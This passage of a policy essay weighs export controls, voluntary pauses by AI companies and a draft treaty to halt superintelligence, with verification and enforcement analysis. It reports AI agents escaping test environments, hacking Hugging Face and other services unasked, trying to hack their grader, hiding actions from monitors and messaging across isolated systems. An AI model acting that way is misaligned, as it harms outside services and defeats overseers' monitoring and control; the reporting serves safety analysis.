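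Supporters reply that the controls kept out most of the chips China would have bought, at very little cost to the government. BIS had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, according to Mint, including one for all of Southeast Asia. Its budget was $191 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought the Chinese AI market could be worth $50 billion in 2026. He wanted permission to sell there, which gave him a reason to choose a high figure, but even a fifth of it would be about fifty times the agency's budget.

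More inspectors might catch more smugglers. BIS expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress funds them. They will need to do more than count servers, because prosecutors say one company used dummy servers to deceive an inspector in December 2025. CNAS suggests using software to verify that chips are not in China, and that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip changes hands.

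So far, the supporters have the stronger argument, at least on computing power. China has the world's second-largest economy and some of its best engineers, but about an eighth of its compute. The American government also chose to allow several of the leaks, since it left the H800 outside the first rule and permitted renting for four years. Those decisions show that it was reluctant to close the gaps, not that it was unable to. The critics may still be right if Chinese factories eventually produce good chips in large numbers.

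### Controlling an input without banning the work

The controls apply to one country, China, while American companies build AI as fast as they can, so they are not expected to reduce total AI development. Mint reported that after the rule on renting took effect, data centres in Southeast Asia began looking for American customers to replace their Chinese ones. Some of the same chips may therefore train different companies' models. The controls are evidence of whether a government can withhold an input to AI development from others, not of whether governments would obey a ban themselves.

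A worldwide ban would be harder for the United States than the chip controls because it would also have to stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The controls were meant to weaken a rival, and apart from chip companies that lost sales, few Americans had to give anything up. American policy has also been unstable, even toward a competitor. In November 2026, days after tightening the rules on renting chips, Trump suggested that in two or three years the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips, which are a newer generation than the H200, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

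Enforcement might be easier if China joined a ban. At present Chinese police have no reason to arrest people who sell smuggled chips, and smugglers can get chips from the millions that factories ship each year. Under a joint ban, China and the United States could register chips and inspect each other's data centres, as the draft treaty proposes. But a government that joined in bad faith could hide a project. Harithas suggests that China could put large clusters at industrial sites such as aluminium smelters, where heavy electricity use looks normal, and that the United States might learn of a major advance only one to two years later, long after a frontier training run would have finished.

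Smuggling would also threaten a ban on superintelligence much more than it threatens export controls. For a country that wants to stay ahead of a competitor, losing 3 per cent of the world's chips to smugglers is a modest failure. But 3 per cent is 660,000 H100-equivalents, and a run on Astra's scale needs about 100,000. The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, and secretly gathering that many would be difficult, but a government that seized about 15 per cent of them would have enough.

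## Pauses by the AI companies themselves, 2023 to 2026

A company that pauses holds back only its own AI, whereas export controls hold back someone else's. Its rivals don't have to join, so if the selection argument is right, the effect should appear here first, with careless companies gaining ground whenever a careful one pauses.

### The open letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called for a six-month pause that was public and verifiable and included all the key developers. It called on governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures. According to The Decoder, the early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

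No leading laboratory stopped. Most of the signatories were not training anything close to GPT-4, so they had nothing to give up, and in July 2023 Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. The people who could have stopped mostly didn't sign, whereas the biologists who signed Berg's letter in 1974 included some who would otherwise have done the experiments themselves. Since careful and careless companies alike carried on, the episode is not evidence for or against the selection effect.

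### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made a more serious commitment that September, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The commitment made no exception for what competitors were doing.

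Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

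Anthropic also gave a safety reason. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the new policy, in which the company warned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic, which might have had to pause, thereby adopted the selection argument as policy. The argument may be correct, but the company had an obvious commercial reason to accept it.

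The change also shows how little a voluntary pledge binds a company, since no court or regulator could have held Anthropic to the old text. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July.

Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down unless regulators stepped in. OpenAI slowed down five months later, after losing control of some of its AI agents.

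### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, agents (AI models that can act on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Nobody had asked them to attack those targets. Amodei writes that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

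OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

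OpenAI also worried that Astra itself might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move that work to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

One of the new precautions is automated monitoring of OpenAI's most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models themselves. If the total supply of chips is fixed, only about 83 of every 100 units of computing power are then left for the models' work, which is like losing almost nine weeks a year. For the work it covers, the monitoring may therefore delay OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. A rival that skipped the monitoring would gain a lasting advantage, as a team in Armstrong's model does by lowering its safety level.

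In September, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. OpenAI also shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

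During those 11 days, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, including reaching the live internet and passing messages between systems that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise also uncovered a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software. Its maintainers have since fixed the flaw, so the pause also benefited people outside OpenAI.

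It is harder to say how much safer OpenAI became. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's delay

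The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and says that no incident, and no credible fear of one, caused it. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into the systems of three organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one.

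UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. The company says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, which makes their parameters harder to steal.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

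Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) optimistically assumes that Anthropic is six model generations away from a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would bring the total to 12 to 18 months.

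The table lists the main pauses of 2026. The last column also includes what Google, a main rival of both companies, released during them.

| Dates | Company | What stopped | How long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From July | OpenAI | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Eased case by case | Work that met the new security rules |
| Summer, announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Other research and product work |
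| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Several weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Smaller research runs; Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |
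| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Research |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Safety research |

### Whether rivals gained

Google did not slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Anthropic's delay, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

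But the pauses almost certainly did not cause these releases. Fithian estimated that training Astra took four to six months, and if Neon took about as long, Google started training it well before Anthropic delayed its own run. If a rival used Anthropic's delay to get ahead, the results would probably not appear until 2027.

Comparing a pause with a developer's lead gives a rough idea of how much ground the developer can lose. Amodei says that a leading American developer is seldom more than a few months ahead of its American rivals, or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, which may be why he calls the delay very substantial. It is 12 to 23 per cent of a six-to-12-month lead over China. OpenAI's 11 days are about an eighth of a three-month lead.

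These figures are upper limits, because neither company stopped everything. Amodei says Anthropic's smaller research runs will make up for only part of the delay. Engineers can also prepare the next run while they wait, as critics of the 2023 letter pointed out. But if AI systems really are doubling the rate of progress, a week's pause now loses almost twice as much progress as it would have without their help.

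Pausing the release of models may affect rivals differently from pausing training. If Anthropic withholds a new model, Chinese developers have less American work to learn from, which may slow them down too.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause did real competitive harm, but they have published no figure for it. Investors seem not to have minded Anthropic's delay much. Its shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, were up about 8 per cent early on the day of the announcement, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

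### Whether the careful were the ones who stopped

In July, OpenAI was careless enough to let a swarm of agents escape, and until then it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. By August it was delaying its largest run and monitoring far more. The incident made OpenAI more careful, which contradicts the selection argument's assumption that each developer is permanently either careful or careless.

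It is also unclear whether the companies that carried on were worse. OpenAI and Anthropic had the best-known accidents of 2026, but Amodei writes that similar, less severe ones happened across the industry. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also refers to models from other frontier laboratories escaping their limits during tests. Comparing companies by their known incidents would be unfair to those that look hardest, because a company that monitored less could have had just as many without knowing. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, much of which might have gone undetected without the broad review it began after July.

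Published safety reports provide a little more evidence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the risk reports of Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google's, for revealing embarrassing and alarming things. He suspects that Meta or xAI could easily get round any legal requirement for such reports if they chose to, and he has the same worry about the other three companies. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use.

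The events of 2026 therefore provide little evidence for or against the selection argument. All the pauses were short and partial. OpenAI paused after its own accidents, so its pauses can't show what happens when a company stops purely out of caution. Anthropic's delay is a better test if Amodei's account of the motive is right, but it was still under way in early December.

Anthropic's November pause fits the prediction that voluntary pauses are likely to come from the leading companies and to end when the others get close. A company with a lead has less to lose by waiting than one that is behind. In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of its rivals' progress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and it was one of the two leading companies when it paused.

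### The case for slowing down together

Amodei proposes to address this problem through coordination. In September he called for "pacing the frontier", which is also the title of an open letter by employees of AI companies. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well. They would use the time to improve monitoring and containment, and to work on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and tests that a powerful model cannot evade. The plan has three steps.

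1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it does what it claims.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states, above all China, while allowing for secret violations.

The first step is meant to provide the verification that an assurance game needs. Altman and Brockman say that when OpenAI paused in September, it did not know what standards its rivals were keeping. A company in that position has to guess whether its rivals will also hold back. Evaluators inside every company could tell it, which would make a promise to slow down more credible.

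The second step needs help from governments, because competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He also suggests capability checkpoints that a model could pass only once its developer had evidence that it was safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also called for common standards because he thinks laboratories cannot handle the risks alone, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*.

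Amodei argues that good practice can spread even without an agreement, in what he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but there is some support for it. Altman said within days that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support too. Musk replied that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he did not commit xAI to any policy. Mowshowitz reports that in practice neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have commercial secrets to protect.

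Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected that AI companies had no need to slow down together. Others distrust the people asking for a slowdown. Karpf accepts that a commercial race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but points out that Amodei's company was ahead and about to sell shares to the public, and does not think the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told Freedom Bunker's readers that he fears the regulator instead, because he thinks rules that only companies with many lawyers can follow would let the leaders shut everyone else out.

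Both critics are right that a leading company can benefit from a rule that slows its competitors. But a company that is behind benefits if only the leaders slow down, so its objections are no less self-interested. Amodei concludes that only a law can make every company comply. He still rejects a ban, and the law he has in mind would let them all keep building. He promises that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out in time.

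## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed plan for making every AI company stop is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with a long commentary. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. They believe the treaty could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it soon, but they admit that governments do not yet want it. They call its numerical limits guesses that need more study.

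The treaty addresses the third premise of the argument from impracticality, that other parties cannot reliably detect breaches or cannot punish them. Its drafters assume that the United States and China will not trust each other, so most of the text is about checking compliance.

### What the treaty would require

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only by consensus, so either could block a decision. A technical body under the council would set the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. In an emergency, its director could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan complicates the plan because TSMC makes its chips there and China claims the island. The drafters suggest that Taiwan accept inspections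 without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction, but its working rules limit training compute.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
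| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that existed before the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is low enough that no developer could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although people could go on using the model. The draft treaty sets a stricter limit on further training because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those are open-weight, so copies will stay in circulation, but governments can try to stop people from making them much stronger.

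Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and list these chips, and to move them if necessary. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and a factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

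Inspectors would also check what the declared chips were doing. They could measure the chips' power use, rerun work the owner had reported, or insist on slow cables between the chips. Training a model needs much faster links than running one, so slow cables would let a data centre run models but not train a large one. If the technical body decided it could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

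The treaty would also ban some research, mainly on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and on improving AI chips. Research on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on compute alone would fail as algorithms improved. There is some precedent, since American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret by default since 1946.

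To enforce the research ban, governments would interview leading researchers and track where they worked. The drafters think only a few hundred people are critical to developing frontier AI. Governments could also pay these researchers to do other work. From 1994, an international centre in Russia found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills to other countries.

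### How long a forbidden run would take

The limit of 16 chips makes sense only alongside the limits on compute. A training run takes

*t* = *C* ÷ (*n* × *r*)

seconds, where *C* is the training compute, *n* is the number of chips and *r* is the number of operations that each chip performs in a second. The drafters assume that *r* is about 10¹⁵. That is faster than an H100 running at 40 per cent of its usual top speed, because they assume that the chips use a simpler 8-bit number format, which doubles the top speed, and reach half of it.

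Sixteen chips then perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, a small group with a legal, unmonitored machine could reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in 625,000 seconds, or about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. The table gives the drafters' figures for other sizes, with the date by which they expect authorities to have registered groups of chips that large.

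| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

These dates do not quite fit the treaty's deadline. Governments would have 120 days to declare every group of more than 16 chips, but the drafters expect that finding the smallest groups will take until the second year. Most AI chips are in a small number of large data centres, which makes the delay less serious. Training spread over many small sites, each below the limit, would be a bigger problem for the treaty.

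A larger hidden site would be a more serious problem. The drafters estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000. A secret project with one hundredth of that median would have 6,600 chips, which would pass 10²² FLOP in 25 minutes and 10²⁴ in 42 hours, so inspectors could not count on catching the run in progress.

Dozens of models above the upper limit are already in use, so passing it would not be a disaster in itself. How long the chips could keep running matters more. In five months, 6,600 chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a little more than the speculative estimate for GPT-5. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about Astra's scale, would take them almost two and a half years. Other governments would therefore have a long time to find the project before it passed the frontier of late 2026, unless it had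 better algorithms or many more chips.

It is uncertain whether they would find it. At OpenAI's average of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the site would draw about 7 megawatts. The drafters think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 chips from satellite images, heat and power lines. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. A project with one hundredth of the smuggled chips would therefore be slightly too small for the drafters to be confident that agencies could find it.

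### Looking for a covert project

Scher, who is also one of the treaty's drafters, lists 28 ways to make countries more confident that others are obeying a ban on AI research. Twelve of them apply to organisations that inspectors already know about, such as OpenAI, and five to chips that governments have declared. Three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Only eight are aimed at covert projects, and Scher gives them in this order of priority:

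1. whistleblowers;
2. spying on people and organisations already known to be high-risk;
3. spying to identify others;
4. interviews with researchers and officials;
5. international search warrants;
6. public orders from national leaders not to take part in forbidden work;
7. lie detectors;
8. sting operations.

He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective. Governments could pay informers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives people who report financial crime 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Treaty members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A similar offer might have brought Soviet weapons scientists forward sooner.

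Other items on the list are weaker. Orders from leaders might discourage a covert project but would not reveal one, and scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none ever has.

Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because only the chips and data centres take up much space, and research needs relatively few of them. He considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. The problem would get worse if AI systems learned to do the research, since a project would then have fewer employees who might reveal it.

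A covert project could still expose itself if it needed more compute than it could hide. Its researchers might develop a better training method on secret chips and then try to use it in a large declared data centre, perhaps disguised as permitted work. Reviewers who checked all the training code there for unfamiliar methods might notice it.

Verification has better prospects at declared data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that countries cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and include rapid algorithmic progress. The main political difficulty is that neither side wants to show the other its code or data. One of the paper's designs would work roughly as follows.

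1. Equipment on the data centre's network calculates a short code from all the data that passes through it. The code does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if somebody altered the data later.
2. The owner sends the data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Programs there confirm that the data match the code, check whether the work broke any rules, and release only the answer.

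Harack and colleagues think engineers might build some devices of this kind within months, since they would not have to redesign the AI chips. But nobody knows how much it would cost, or how long it would take, to put them in every large data centre.

The drafters' belief that their treaty would work immediately therefore looks optimistic. In its defense, they can point to on-site inspectors and the rule that owners must switch off chips nobody can check. But if inspectors needed the new equipment to do their job, the treaty might shut down a great deal of permitted AI in its first years, which would make it much less popular.

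*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on big AI projects. It is a working paper from the American research organisation RAND and had not yet been peer reviewed. Three of the methods are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

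Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until engineers have developed them much further. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies need less preparation, but the paper rates their effectiveness as unclear. It also treats ruling out hidden data centres as a separate task from checking known ones, because inspectors can't use a sensor to monitor a building where it hasn't been installed. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would include the 6,600 hidden chips but not a group just above the treaty's limit of 16.

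All three works express more confidence about known data centres than about secret ones. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because Scher also contributed to Harack's report, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage contributed to both Harack's and Baker's.

### What a suspicious government would do

If an informer or a satellite image pointed to a secret data centre, a member of the treaty could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet veto in the UN Security Council weakened the Biological Weapons Convention in much the same way. Blocking an inspection would at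 least look suspicious, and both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites.

Under the draft treaty, a member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could act without the council's approval. It would normally begin with sanctions. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or bomb the data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action and could punish a member that had misused the power. The same rules would apply to states that never signed.

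The threat might deter a small country, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, since an air strike on a nuclear power could start a war whatever both sides had promised. The threat could also make governments keep inspectors out, as Iran has done since the attacks on its nuclear sites.

The drafters chose to let countries keep their AI chips, which leaves little warning if a country openly breaks the treaty. A country that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the upper limit in less than three hours. If governments had destroyed the chips and closed the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The drafters considered that option but decided that the benefits of running today's AI were worth the shorter warning.

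They also admit that leaders might come to weigh the danger of a rival's covert project succeeding despite the treaty against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. The made-up numbers in the earlier example show how that choice might look to a government that saw itself as the cautious developer. Racing would carry a 16 per cent risk of disaster, so staying in the treaty would be safer unless *q*, here the chance that the rival is cheating and succeeds, was above 40 per cent. If the government thought there was an even chance that its rival was cheating, and a 30 per cent chance that a cheat would succeed, it would put *q* at 15 per cent and the risk from staying at 6 per cent (0.4 × 0.15).

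But governments also care who wins. If this government thought its rival's success was as bad as a disaster, racing would give it a 72 per cent chance of a good outcome (0.8 × 0.9) and a 28 per cent chance of a bad one. It would then want to stay in the treaty only if *q* was below 28 per cent. Its estimate of *q* might also be wrong. American intelligence once fed the Soviet Union false evidence of a secret biological weapons programme, and a rumour about a hidden data centre could mislead a government in a similar way. Verification therefore has to show when rivals are complying as well as when they are cheating.

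A member could legally leave the treaty on 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to remove or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making machines, and it could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. A government that wanted to race would be unlikely to accept those terms, and would do better to cheat in secret or expel the inspectors, as North Korea did. The drafters mention a stronger safeguard in which American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's data centres, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's chips, though both governments would find this hard to accept.

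### Worldwide policing and permanence

In 2023 Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who helped draft the treaty) argued that a lasting ban on AI would need worldwide policing and would tend to become permanent. The treaty was written later, but it is a good test of both claims.

To police the treaty, governments would track the trade in AI chips, watch for people collecting them, and monitor the careers of researchers who had done nothing wrong. Some of Scher's proposals go further and would let inspectors oversee monitoring software on researchers' work computers, or require researchers to work in secure rooms without their own phones. Scher warns that bad actors could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

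Most people would notice little of the treaty at first, because hardly anyone owns half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. A single H100 now needs 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, in little more than three years one chip could achieve within a year what now takes 10²⁴ operations, and the police would have to worry about single chips. The research ban is meant to prevent this, so the treaty would spare ordinary computer users mainly by subjecting researchers to closer monitoring.

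The treaty would also give the United States and China unusual power over other governments. The two could amend it by agreeing between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations unless the council admitted them.

The drafters reply that carrying on without a treaty is the greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They also point out that close supervision of dangerous industries is normal. For example, American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. To prevent abuse, the drafters suggest defining the new powers narrowly, having several countries share control of them, and making their use public.

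This reply is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon and think its makers could control it, but people who expect it in fifty years, or never, would be accepting real surveillance now to avoid a dictatorship that may not come. Better technology might narrow the disagreement. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe would let a foreign government learn only whether a company had broken the rules. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

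The claim that the ban would be permanent has weaker support. The treaty would have no end date, and because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block any attempt to relax the ban. But governments have relaxed many earlier restrictions. The NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA within several years, and the United States gave up most of its encryption controls.

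Arms treaties have often ended sooner than some of their members wanted, and Finke gives several examples. Japan used its right to end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, has expired. But members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995. On this record, an AI treaty seems at least as likely to collapse early as to last forever, especially since its members would give up so much money by keeping it.

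### How a halt would end

The drafters want the halt to last until building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest several signs that it might be time to lift the restrictions. Alignment researchers would have a record of solving problems over many years, and experts would agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would have strong controls on misuse, and a single, cautious project would build superintelligence under worldwide monitoring.

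A common objection is that a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. The drafters answer that early systems may not be able to solve the hardest problems, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with the work. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but do not think anyone can be sure it would be long enough.

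Finke has studied in more detail how such a treaty could end, assuming a compute cap that China and NATO members have signed. The obvious way to relax the treaty is to raise the cap in steps. Finke looked for a model in treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none states conditions for ending altogether. They mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave.

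The table shows Finke's own judgements, not measurements, of seven conditions for relaxing the cap. Accuracy means that the condition tracks the real danger, and verifiability means that everyone can tell whether it has been met. The other two columns show how much freedom the condition leaves each government and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
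|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Decide the conditions later | – | – | High | Medium |

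Every option for ending the ban has a flaw that somebody could exploit. Companies that expected the ban to end on a known date could spend the last year preparing an enormous training run. Somebody who wanted the ban to continue could cause an AI incident on purpose. Progress on safety is the most accurate condition, but it is hard to judge. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

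Finke therefore recommends postponing the hardest decision, which is how to set the conditions for relaxing the treaty. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose these conditions. They would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any member could withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, a period chosen because a country outside the treaty might build a frontier data centre in about that time.

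This plan largely answers the fear of a permanent ban, but it could let the ban end too early. A government that wanted to start building again could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension, and wait for the treaty to run out. Under MIRI's draft, a government that wanted the ban to continue could just as easily refuse to relax it. The choice between the two plans depends on whether it would be worse to end the ban too early or keep it too long. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would much rather keep it too long, whereas Kurzweil would worry more about patients who died waiting for treatments.

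The drafters write that the treaty may not last as long as it needs to, and that a different approach to AI might one day need far fewer chips. If researchers keep finding better algorithms despite the research ban, governments will have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary home computers will be powerful enough to be dangerous. The drafters do not know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

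## National bans proposed in 2026, and the states that might refuse

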